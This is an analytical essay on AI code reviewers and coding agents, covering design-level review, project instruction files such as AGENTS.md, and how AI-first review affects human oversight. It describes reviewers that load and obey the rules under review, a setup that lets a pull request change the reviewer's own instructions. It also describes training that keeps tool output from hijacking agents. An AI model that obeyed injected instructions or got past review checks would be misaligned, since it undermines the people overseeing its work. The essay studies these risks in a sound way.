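At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Other company tools also have much higher uptake than the 16.6% that Zhong and colleagues found for AI suggestions in open-source projects. Maddila and colleagues cite 40% for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's recommended practices. They also cite 73.8% for a tool studied by Cihan and colleagues, though pull requests there took longer to close. The definitions of uptake differ, and employees may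 feel more obliged than volunteers to respond to a tool their employer has installed.

Google's AutoCommenter contrasts with Meta, where best-practice comments had the lowest relative acceptance of any theme. Google's developers calibrated their tool over several rounds before it reached 40%. Engineers may be more willing to accept comments about good practice when the comments refer to rules their company has adopted than when the standard comes from the model.

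### Writing the project's rules down

All four products read instructions from files in the project, so a team can ask for design comments that the defaults leave out. OpenAI has tested this remedy, which Zhang and colleagues recommended but didn't try. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) reports that Codex found 98% of the required problems when it had the project's rules, compared with 58.3% without them.

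One of the rules protects an interface between Codex and another OpenAI product, Codex Cloud. A component of Codex sends an experimental notification called `rawResponseItem/completed`. If someone tidying the code renamed it `rawResponseItem/done`, the program would still compile, and a reviewer who saw only the diff would have no reason to object. But Codex Cloud listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. The rule requires the AI reviewer to look for breaking changes in these notifications, even while they are experimental.

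This is a design-level concern, and the AI reviewer can raise it because a person has already done most of the thinking. Someone knew that Codex Cloud used the notification, decided that the name had to stay and wrote that down. A team could likewise write "only the billing service may email customers about invoices", and an AI reviewer would have a good chance of objecting to the duplicate reminder. Writing such a rule would be much harder before anyone had thought of adding a second reminder.

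The test probably overstates how much rules would help an AI reviewer make the design comments that human reviewers ordinarily make, because OpenAI chose the required findings to fit the rules. Many concerns in real reviews arise only once and fit no rule. Srikanth doesn't give the number of test cases or the false-alarm rate, although the tests included harmless changes that resembled violations. He reports that broad instructions could easily create noise, and recommends a few narrow rules that each give the author an acceptable alternative.

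In the Linux kernel study, by contrast, a searchable record of past design decisions did little to improve recall until Zhou and colleagues added a procedure for using it. This may be because a rule states directly what to look for, while with a record of an old discussion, the model has to work out whether the same considerations apply.

Teams can't rely on writing everything they know into an AI reviewer's instructions. GitHub warns that Copilot may overlook instructions in very long files and not always follow every instruction. It suggests starting with 10 to 20 specific instructions. Anthropic also advises keeping the review file short, because length dilutes the most important rules.

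Products also differ in how severely they rate a broken rule. In Gemini Code Assist, violations of a project's style guide usually meet the severity threshold, so writing down a naming convention makes comments about it more likely. Claude Code review treats violations of the project's general instructions as nits unless the team changes this in a separate review file. Anthropic's sample review file limits naming and refactoring suggestions to nits and allows no more than five nits per review. A team that copies the sample will see fewer design comments than one that writes no review file.

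### Asking a model for design problems

A team without written rules could ask the AI reviewer to look for design problems. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts that do this, written by engineers at Ericsson, a telecoms company. The detailed prompt lists architecture, design patterns, naming, readability and maintainability alongside bugs and performance. Another asks about "code design" but defines it as problems with algorithms, data operations, function calls and the order of operations, many of which other researchers would call functional problems.

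The evaluation doesn't show whether these prompts worked, because it used a different one, which asked the model to suggest improvements in under 50 words and didn't mention design. Eight experienced developers judged the resulting reviews of ten Java methods, and Ramesh and colleagues counted 6 positive, 8 neutral and 10 negative comments from the developers. The developers liked suggestions for more meaningful variable names, so the model could raise naming concerns without a specific request.

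Ericsson's tool used small open models from the Llama 2 and Code Llama families and gave them only the changed lines and the surrounding method. Whatever the prompt, a model could not detect from this that a function already exists elsewhere or belongs in a different class. Nine developers used the tool in their own work for fifteen days, and four said it saved them time. When asked about unsatisfactory reviews, three said the reviews focused on irrelevant areas.

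The car-software company WirelessCar gave its experimental tool much more context. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues connected OpenAI's o4-mini to the diff, the rest of the repository and the ticket explaining the purpose of the change, partly because they expected a model without that context to overlook architectural concerns. The ten developers who tried the tool still attributed many of its limitations to missing information, including architectural documents and internal conventions. The study examined developers' experience of the tool and didn't count its design comments, so it doesn't show whether the extra context helped the tool raise design concerns.

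More specific requests seem to help in teaching. *WIP* (2025) examines feedback from GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek on students' code, and reports that listing design principles in the prompt guided the models' focus. One example is a request to find violations of SOLID, DRY and KISS. SOLID is a set of five principles for object-oriented design, DRY ("don't repeat yourself") warns against duplication, and KISS ("keep it simple, stupid") warns against needless complexity. In a sample answer, a model flags code that writes log messages inside a controller, the part of a program that handles requests, and recommends moving the logging to a separate service.

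This comment is about design, but it follows from a textbook principle that applies to almost any program. Student exercises have little history and few outside callers, so a reviewer can rely on general principles more often than in a large company's codebase. Crupi and colleagues' results suggest that maintainers' comments more often depend on facts about the particular project. Asking an AI reviewer for SOLID violations might therefore raise the share of its comments that are about design a good deal without much improving its recall of human reviewers' concerns.

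The few measured results from outside the classroom suggest that simply asking an AI reviewer to look for design concerns may not work well. GPT-4 Turbo approved every name even when Crupi and colleagues asked about names directly, and without DesignLore, the OpenCode agent missed most of the kernel trade-offs despite instructions to look for them. The agent did much better with DesignLore's step-by-step procedure, so a detailed procedure may work better than a general request.

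None of the studies covered here tests one current model on the same pull requests with both a default prompt and a prompt that asks for design problems, then measures what share of the human reviewers' design concerns the model raises with each. Such an experiment would also need a third prompt that only asks for more comments, to separate the effect of asking about design from the effect of writing more.

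## Review of the files that instruct coding agents

The rule that protects `rawResponseItem/completed` is in `AGENTS.md`, a file of plain-language instructions that Codex reads before it starts work. Claude Code reads a similar file, `CLAUDE.md`. Teams use these files to tell coding agents how to build and test a project, where its parts are and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public GitHub repositories have one, according to a count that *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) cites.

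Changes to these files need review too, but no compiler or test can show whether a rule is true or necessary. A program will fail if it calls a function that doesn't exist, but a reviewer has to decide whether the project needs a rule like "keep every function under 20 lines". Reviewers of instruction files constantly have to judge whether a change should exist, a question that code review benchmarks leave out.

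Bad rules cause problems because agents tend to follow them. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied an `AGENTS.md` file that told agents to run the tests in a folder that no longer existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed the bugs it was given, but in 19 of 40 runs its first check of the fix ran no tests. The researchers recorded 732 runs in three projects, and in about a third of the runs the file contained an outdated line. The agents worked around the outdated lines but never corrected one.

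### What people and AI reviewers object to

In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou studied how people and AI tools review the files that instruct coding agents. They collected 2,870 pull requests that changed at least one instruction file, from 2,246 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. Only 792 of the pull requests (27.6%) received a comment that raised a genuine concern about the file. Many reviewers discussed only the code in the same pull request. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) found even less discussion. Of 383 pull requests that changed the instruction files of 100 popular projects, 17 (4.4%) had relevant human discussion of the file.

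Yang and his co-authors sorted the comments into 16 kinds of concern. They couldn't see who had written each comment, although AI comments are often recognizable by their style.

| Concern | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, formatting and layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Missing content | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Factual errors | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Triviality: the rule adds nothing | 5.6% | 0.4% |
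| Overreach: the rule or file shouldn't exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Placement: the rule belongs elsewhere | 3.6% | 0.6% |

These are shares of all comments, including the 39.5% of AI comments that only summarised the change and the 18.9% of human comments that only approved it. Among comments that raised a concern, the contrast on formatting is sharper, at about a third of AI comments and 4% of human ones.

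Overreach and triviality both concern whether a rule is warranted. In Quarkus, a Java framework, a reviewer questioned a rule about a feature called `onlyIf`, asking "are we certain we want AIs to be using onlyIf?" The rule could be a bad idea even if it was accurate and clearly written. In the video-call program Jitsi Meet, a reviewer objected that some text "just lists dependencies" and did nothing useful. Together, the two concerns make up 9.5% of human comments (roughly 255) and 0.6% of AI comments (about a dozen).

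Such concerns are harder to find in code review. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines 600 rejected pull requests by coding agents and attributes only 24 of the rejections (4%) to unwanted features. A share of rejections isn't comparable with a share of comments, but it suggests why researchers have had few examples to work with.

Yang and colleagues also looked at 139 pull requests with AI-written instruction files that both a person and an AI tool had reviewed. In 109 of them (78%), the person raised at least one concern that the AI tool had missed. The AI review was therefore no substitute for the human one, but the paper doesn't report how often the AI tool raised concerns that the person had missed, so this doesn't show that the people were better reviewers.

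### Three agents with the whole repository

The AI reviewers on GitHub may have written little about warrant because nobody had asked them to look closely at instruction files. Yang and colleagues therefore ran three tools on 446 of the pull requests, in which people had raised 1,912 concerns. Each tool used its own review command and could see the full repository and the pull request's title and description, but it had no web access and only a shortened project history.

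Two people judged whether each AI review raised the same concern as the human reviewer. They counted a match even if the wording or the proposed remedy differed, so this test avoids the problem with c-CRAB's stricter tests.

| Concern | Raised by people | OpenCode (DeepSeek-v4-pro) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing content | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
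| Factual errors | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Invented files or practices | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triviality | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overreach | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Placement | 94 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All 16 kinds | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

Together, the three tools matched 132 concerns, or 6.9%. In 347 of the 446 pull requests, none of them matched anything.

In one case, the AI reviewer praised a flaw that a human reviewer pointed out. An instruction file for Microsoft's Azure tools in the Go language told agents to avoid an old `services/` directory that didn't exist. OpenCode listed "Correct folder structure" among the file's strengths because of this instruction. Searching the repository would have revealed the error.

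Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. In their comments to an author, Codex and Claude Code both listed Java 25 as the latest version with long-term support, although a human reviewer had confirmed that it was Java 21. Java 25 is a real long-term-support release from September 2025, but the paper describes it as an invention. The tools apparently applied newer facts to an older pull request, which is a risk of testing current models on old reviews.

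### Is the blindness structural?

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to the concerns that most need human judgment. They say the tools can check a rule against something external, such as a file path, but can't judge whether the rule should exist.

The test results don't fit this account well. Counting each tool's attempt at each concern separately, the tools matched 2 of 228 formatting concerns (0.9%) and 11 of 294 overreach concerns (3.7%). OpenCode and Claude Code each matched 5.1% of the overreach concerns, slightly more than their overall rates. They also matched none of the concerns about invented files or practices, many of which a tool could have checked by searching the repository. The numbers are small, but they don't show that the tools did better on concerns they could check than on concerns that need judgment.

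The three tools missed nearly all of the formatting concerns in the test, probably because they weren't checking for them. AI reviewers can detect typos, and they raised formatting more often than any other concern on real pull requests. The tools may have missed other concerns for the same reason.

The default review prompts of coding assistants make it plausible that they would miss unnecessary rules in instruction files. The first version of OpenCode's built-in review prompt, from 2025, makes bugs the "primary focus" and rules out comments on style preferences. It tells the assistant to check whether code fits the existing codebase, but not whether the change is needed. A review prompt that OpenAI (2025) published for Codex limits comments to actionable problems, such as those that affect correctness, performance or maintainability. A third-party copy of Anthropic's older `/review` prompt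 also focuses on code, listing correctness, conventions, performance, tests and security. None of these prompts tells the assistant to check whether a plain-language rule is needed.

Codex also wrote very little. About a third of its reviews (141 of 446) were under 600 characters, and the paper describes them as single-sentence dismissals. This explains Codex's last place better than it explains the low scores in general. Even if the pull requests with these short reviews contained a third of the human reviewers' concerns and Codex matched none of them, its recall on the rest would be only about 1.9%. OpenCode and Claude Code wrote fuller reviews, and their recall was still below 4%.

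The researchers also did not score a second human reviewer. This omission matters even more here than in the code benchmarks, because a third of the 1,912 concerns are about missing content and an instruction file could include almost anything. Two maintainers who each ask for one more rule will often ask for different ones.

The strongest remaining evidence that the tools can't recognize some concerns is their record on triviality. They matched one such concern in 438 attempts, when their average rate would have produced about 12. However, a much smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did well on a similar judgment when asked about it directly. Dos Santos and colleagues gave the model a description of one flaw at a time and asked whether an instruction file contained it. For the flaw of repeating rules that automatic style checkers normally enforce, the model flagged 62 of 100 files, and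 one of the researchers confirmed 58 of them, a precision of 93%.

For comparison with that figure, flagging every file would have been right at least 58% of the time, since at least 58 of the files had the flaw. The researchers didn't measure how many flawed files the model missed. The model also did worse at finding rules that contradict each other, where only 16 of 28 reports were correct. Still, it could pick out redundant rules when someone described the problem, so it isn't inherently unable to judge whether a rule is useful. The tools in the larger test seem to have missed design concerns at least partly because they weren't told what to look for. Running them again with a prompt that lists the 16 concerns would show how much difference that makes.

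### A reviewer that loads the rules under review

Yang and colleagues also give a more specific reason for calling the problem structural. A coding agent normally loads a project's instruction file as its own instructions, so if a pull request changes that file, the AI reviewer may load the new version and obey the rules it is supposed to be judging. They compare this to asking a constitution to question itself.

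GitHub (2026) announced in July that Copilot code review would read instruction files from the branch under review instead of the branch that the change would be merged into. This lets a team try out new instructions before adopting them, but it also lets a developer change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing.

The paper reports that the tools followed the rules under review in several cases, but it doesn't list or count them, so it is unclear how much this affected the test. The existing data could be used to check whether loading a file makes a tool miss problems in it. Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` and Codex loads `AGENTS.md`, so if loading has this effect, each tool should do worse on its own file than on the other's.

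An experiment on coding rather than reviewing gives a better idea of what loading an instruction file does. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. For example, one file asked for `print` while every module used `logging`. They had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

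In 79 of 80 runs, Claude Code pointed out that a rule in the file conflicted with the project, but it usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report every inconsistency. Both agents then reported conflicts in every run, and 91.4% of their choices followed the code.

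Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how models rank what they read. A model receives the instruction file as an instruction and code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a file can't take control of an agent. Even so, one sentence was enough to overcome the effect of this ranking. However, the experiment covered only conflicts that an agent could check against the code. It is still untested whether a similar sentence would make an agent question a rule that is accurate but unnecessary.

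### What carries over to code

The recall of 1.3% to 3.9% shouldn't be applied to code review. Claude Code and Codex did far better on c-CRAB's code concerns, although the scoring and probably the models differed. The shortage of AI comments about warrant is more likely to carry over to code review, because the default code-review prompts contain no instruction to check it either.

Whether an AI reviewer can raise a design concern probably depends a lot on where the evidence is. If the online shop's billing service is in the same repository as the new reminder function, an agent that searches for existing invoice emails can discover that the function is redundant. But it can't tell from the code whether the shop's managers have decided to stop sending reminders altogether. The question about `onlyIf` was of this second kind because it depended on what the maintainers wanted. Better search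 should help AI reviewers recognise duplicated work, but to recognise unwanted work they need either a record of the decision or someone to ask.

The problem of self-chosen instructions applies directly to code, because a pull request can change both code and an instruction file, as 1,360 of the 2,870 pull requests in Yang and colleagues' data did. Suppose the shop's `AGENTS.md` contains the rule "only the billing service may email customers about invoices", and a pull request adds the reminder function and deletes the rule. An AI reviewer that loads its instructions from the main branch still has the rule as a reason to object, but one that loads them from the new branch has to notice the deletion in the diff and work out why the rule mattered.

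## Design problems in code written by AI assistants

If the developer at the online shop asks a coding assistant for the reminder function and the assistant writes it without mentioning the billing service's emails, somebody else has to notice the duplication.

GitHub comments on agent-written code give some idea of the problems that assistants leave for others to find. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected pull requests by five coding agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) up to August 2025. The data include 33,596 pull requests in projects with more than 100 stars. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, to assign each of the 19,450 inline comments on 3,177 of these pull requests to one of 12 themes. The model produced usable labels for 19,007 comments.

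| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Features, logic and correct function | 38.5% |
| Restructuring, simplification and redundancy | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting, including renames | 10.3% |
| Reverting or restoring something | 10% |
| The other seven themes | About 16% |

The table groups names with indentation and duplicated logic with unused code, so it gives no separate figure for names or duplicated logic. Some design comments are probably in the largest theme, whose keywords include "approach", "pattern" and "helper". The 10% of comments about reverting are requests to restore a file or undo part of the change, so they are the closest to the question of whether a change should exist. Haider and Zimmermann think these requests reflect unnecessary changes by agents. The model's labels matched one researcher's on only 79% of 571 comments, so differences of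 a percentage point or two between themes mean little.

### Who wrote the comments

Haider and Zimmermann don't report how many of the comments came from people. Their total equals the number of rows in the dataset's table of inline comments, so they apparently included comments from bots.

Two other studies of the same dataset come close to filling the gap. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that people wrote 28% of 39,122 comments on the agents' pull requests. But that total matches the table of general discussion comments, and people's share of the inline comments could be quite different. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) classified 7,416 comments by reviewer bots. These can't simply be subtracted from the 19,450, because they span 4,532 pull requests and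 Haider and Zimmermann's sample has only 3,177.

These studies don't show whether people ask agents for restructuring more often than bots do. Refactoring requests made up 5.5% of the bots' comments, compared with 14% for people, but 55.5% of the bots' comments were in an "other" category, mostly feedback on configuration. Without that category, the bots' share rises to about 12%.

Most agent-written pull requests receive no inline comments. Haider and Zimmermann's sample contains 3,177 of the 33,596 pull requests, or 9.5%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports a consistent figure, with no recorded review comments on 90.6% of pull requests. Codex's pull requests averaged 0.05 human comments, the fewest of any agent, while Copilot's received the most comments of nearly every kind. The themes in the table therefore describe the changes that someone chose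 to discuss, and they provide very little information about Codex's code.

Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects and found visible human participation in nearly equal shares, 30.1% and 30.8%, so this silence doesn't seem to be due to the author being a machine. (A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without commenting.) The content of the comments differed more. On agent-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were commands to an AI tool, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 1.6% on human-written ones.

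### Code that already exists

El Zanaty traced most design issues in her OpenStack sample to developers' limited knowledge of the rest of the codebase. An agent that reads only part of a repository might introduce the same kinds of issues, and more of them in a large project.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used a program to look up the names in review comments and check whether they belonged to existing code outside the change. Of the 92,042 comments that non-bot accounts left on agents' pull requests, 6.5% referred to such code. For example, a reviewer of an agent's documentation for Arize's Phoenix project suggested giving more prominence to `async_evaluate_dataframe`, a function defined in a file that the agent hadn't touched.

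The odds of a reference rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. At that rate, a share of 6.5% would rise to about 8.6% in a project ten times as large. But references also rose with project size on human-written pull requests, and Farrag found no robust difference between agents and people. The true shares are probably higher, because the program misses many references, such as "Don't we already have something for this?", which contains no name to look up.

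Review comments also can't reveal duplication that reviewers overlook, so *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures it in the code. The paper uses a model to represent every function as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the function does. For each new function in a pull request, it finds the most similar existing function, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The pull request's score is the highest of these similarities.

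In 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents often ignore opportunities to reuse code. They may well be right, but agents could also score higher just by adding more functions. Each pull request's score is the maximum across the functions it adds, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how many functions each group added. The results also come from only one project.

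The paper also claims that reviewers overlook this redundancy because they react more warmly to agents' code. A sentiment classifier found more neutral and joyful comments, but also more sadness, on agents' pull requests, and more anger and disgust on people's. This doesn't show that reviewers missed anything. The sentiment data came from 3,858 pull requests across many Python projects, and Huang and colleagues didn't check whether the reviewers of the redundant crewAI changes had pointed out the duplication. A reviewer could do that in a neutral comment, such as "This already exists in `utils.py`." Reading the comments on the highest-scoring pull requests would have been a much better test.

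### Passing the tests and breaking the design

Coding benchmarks have mostly measured whether an agent's code passes tests, but many design problems don't make tests fail. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also measured whether the code respects design constraints, such as which errors a function should catch and which it should pass on to its caller. They extracted constraints from old review discussions and linked 1,787 of them to 495 real issues in six projects. Agents then tried to resolve the issues, and three language models voted on whether each patch respected the constraints that applied to it.

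| Agent and model | Passed tests | Met all applicable constraints | Broke at least one | No constraint applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (harder issues) | 43% | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70% | 33% | 43% | 24% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that at most half of the patches satisfied the design constraints. This figure counts patches to which no constraint applied as unsatisfactory. When at least one constraint applied, Gemini 3 Pro's patches satisfied all that applied 54% of the time. The standard is also demanding, because an issue has between three and four constraints on average and a single violation fails the patch. An agent that satisfied each of four constraints 86% of the time would satisfy all four only 55% of the time.

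The paper also reports almost no statistical connection between passing the tests and respecting the design. For Gemini 3 Pro, 45% of the patches that passed the tests met the constraints (84 of 187), compared with 36% of those that failed (20 of 56). The paper states that this analysis leaves out patches to which no constraint applied, but its result for Gemini 3 Pro (p = 0.2858) follows exactly from these counts, which include such patches as violations. The real connection could therefore be stronger or weaker. Either way, more than a third of the patches in each of the four rows broke a constraint, and over 40% did in one row, so a high pass rate doesn't guarantee good design.

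One of the issues, from the web framework Django, concerned duplicate database results. Live-SWE-agent added a call to `distinct()`, which passed every test. Django had accepted the same fix from a human contributor years earlier, then reverted it because it didn't work properly with the PostgreSQL database. The developers settled on a different approach nearly ten years later. The agent missed the same design consideration as the people who first approved the fix. Yu and colleagues don't compare the agents' code with human first drafts, which would presumably break some design constraints too, since reviewers had to explain those constraints.

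Telling the agents about the relevant constraints and asking them to revise their patches lowered the violation rate by at most 6.35 percentage points, and the rate stayed above 30%. Some of the remaining violations may be judging errors, since the judges' verdicts differed from those of human experts about a fifth of the time. Still, the small improvement resembles the Linux kernel result, where access to past decisions helped little by itself.

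### What a maintainer would merge

Another approach is to ask maintainers what they would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that maintainers wouldn't accept. Lu's team at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write tasks and grading criteria for their own code. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to merge it. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

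One task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a C++ project. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. This design failed a blocker. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's current output would have caught the problem. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there.

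Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The next-highest model scored 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The model's average score was 49.1%, but the share of its solutions that maintainers would accept could be higher. Blocked solutions score zero and no solution can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of them must have cleared every blocker. The score also covers correctness and the quality of the agent's tests, so it doesn't measure design problems alone. There is no human score to compare it with. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding mishandled edge cases in the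 originals. Some of the merged human code might not clear the blockers either.

### Mentioning a problem and fixing it unasked

An agent that comes across a misleading name or a function in the wrong place while fixing a bug has good reason to leave it alone, because people often want a narrow change and have to check every extra edit. FrontierCode includes limits on which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may change, and an unnecessary refactoring can reduce a solution's score to zero. Meta's drift score also rises when an agent makes changes that are clearly out of scope.

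These are reasons not to fix the problem, but they are much weaker reasons not to mention it. Suppose the developer at the online shop asks an assistant to stop `process` crashing when a customer has no unpaid invoices, which takes one extra check. If the assistant also splits the function in two to get rid of `flag`, it has to edit all forty places that call it, and a reviewer has to read forty edits that nobody requested. If it fixes the crash and adds, "`flag` is hard to understand where the function is called; I left it as it is," the developer spends a few seconds reading the note.

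Fatima and colleagues found that the more comments reviewer bots left on a pull request, the less relevant those comments were on average. The correlation was weak (−0.2), and complicated changes may attract more comments of every kind. Even so, a developer who gets many side comments with every bug fix will probably stop reading them. Cognition describes an ideal agent as one that works without repeated clarifications, so questions have a drawback too.

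The timing of an objection also matters. The assistant can wait until the end of the task to point out a poor name in existing code. Doubts about whether to build a function at all, or about an interface that other code will soon depend on, are most useful before the assistant writes the code.

FrontierCode can't show how often assistants raise design problems, because its six grading methods examine only the agent's code and tests. An agent that warns the user about a bad interface gets the same score as one that stays silent. The closest evidence is Xu and Wu's experiment with contradictory instruction files. Claude Code (Sonnet 5.5) nearly always mentioned the conflict, while Codex (GPT-6 Sol) hardly ever did until the user's instructions asked for it. So assistants can differ greatly in what they mention by default, and users can change this by adding an instruction. But a rule that contradicts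 the code is easier to spot than a vague name or a redundant feature.

A direct experiment could use three kinds of task in real repositories: a request for a function that the project already has, a request that leaves an important interface choice open, and a bug fix next to a misleading name. Each task would need a matching version without the problem. An assistant that objected to 60% of the redundant requests but also to 50% of the sensible ones would show little ability to tell them apart. The researchers would record separately whether the assistant asked before starting, mentioned the problem afterwards, fixed it unasked or did nothing. They would run every task with default instructions and again with one added sentence: "Mention design problems you notice, but don't fix them unless I ask." Maintainers who didn't know which instructions the assistant had received could then judge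 whether each remark was worth the interruption.

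## What happens to human oversight when AI reviews first

If the assistant that writes the duplicate reminder doesn't mention the billing service, and the AI reviewer doesn't either, a person may receive the pull request with a clean review already attached and approve it. The general argument for worrying about this has four steps:

1. Coding assistants produce more code than people can read closely.
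2. Teams use AI reviewers to filter it.
3. People then look mainly at what the AI reviewer has flagged.
4. Concerns that the AI reviewer rarely raises can therefore go unseen, even if a person approves every change.

Trębacz, who works on OpenAI's code reviewer, said in a November 2025 talk that AI-written code is growing exponentially and human attention isn't keeping up. Public records only loosely support this. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI tools, and 16% showed some human participation. But recorded human participation was hardly more common on human-written pull requests in the same projects.

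AI filtering of code reviews is already routine. At Meta, some engineers can merge their own changes when the AI reviewer finds nothing that needs attention. The benchmarks suggest that AI reviewers miss design-level concerns more often than local defects. The claim about where people look is the least certain part of the argument and needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Starting from an AI review

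*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, the 2024 study in which GPT-4 found 42% of the problems planted in small programs, was mainly a test of how an AI review affects the person who reads it. The researchers collected 72 reviews from 29 professional developers, 24 in each of three conditions:

- Some developers reviewed a program without AI help.
- Some started from a GPT-4 review and could keep, edit or delete its comments.
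- Some started from a review that listed every planted problem and nothing else. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that a tool had generated it.

Most of the planted problems were evolvability issues, such as duplicated code, overly long methods, and documentation that didn't match the code. The experiment is therefore relevant to design as well as bugs.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review first | Complete review first |
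|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (average) | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
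| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started with the 42% of problems that GPT-4 had found ended up with 50%, the same as developers who worked unaided. If they had searched as well as the unaided developers, and what they found had been independent of what GPT-4 found, the total would have been about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). A total that high is unlikely because people and models both find the easy problems, but the developers still added very little, only 8 percentage points.

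Individual developers commented on about as many lines of code in every condition, but those who started from GPT-4's review tended to comment on the same places as each other. In one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised a total of eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues among three reviewers who had GPT-4's comments. This overlap matters for oversight because a second human reviewer is most useful when they look somewhere the first one didn't.

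However, the developers still looked for issues themselves. Not counting the comments they kept from the review they were given, they raised about 4.7 issues when they started from GPT-4's review and 5.6 when they started from the complete one. Unaided developers raised 7.7, but about two of those were planted problems that the complete review already included. So the complete review apparently didn't stop developers from raising other issues.

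Those other issues were mostly less serious. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity on a scale from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra issues raised by unaided developers 1.8, and those raised by GPT-4 1.6. The two raters' agreement was modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.32.

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Developers who found every planted problem felt hardly more confident than those who found half, so a reviewer's confidence may indicate little about what they have missed.

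The experiment is small, and Tufano and colleagues warn that it may lack statistical power. They estimate that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted problem, but the standard error is large enough that the review could have halved or doubled those odds. They also don't report separately how often people found the problems that GPT-4 had missed, which would be the most direct test of the oversight argument. The programs needed no specialist knowledge, so nobody had to judge whether a project needed a feature.

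### Other studies of how people respond

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cited this experiment as a reason not to over-trust AI reviews, although the experiment used GPT-4, which is now far behind current models. Other studies test parts of the same question, but they mostly measure time or preference rather than what people overlook.

At WirelessCar, Aðalsteinsson and colleagues built one version of their tool that reviewed the change before the developer did and another that only answered the developer's questions. They designed the second partly to avoid steering the developer's attention. The ten developers generally preferred the version that reviewed first, especially for large or unfamiliar pull requests. But developers are also least likely to notice that an AI review has missed something when the code is unfamiliar.

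*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomized trials at Meta in which human reviewers took longer when they saw AI-written patches responding to their comments. Feedback from engineers suggested that reviewers felt obliged to check the patches as well as the original code. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), Cihan and colleagues surveyed developers at a company that had adopted an AI reviewer. Of those surveyed, 68.8% saw a minor improvement in code quality, though some worried that the tool missed critical issues a person would catch.

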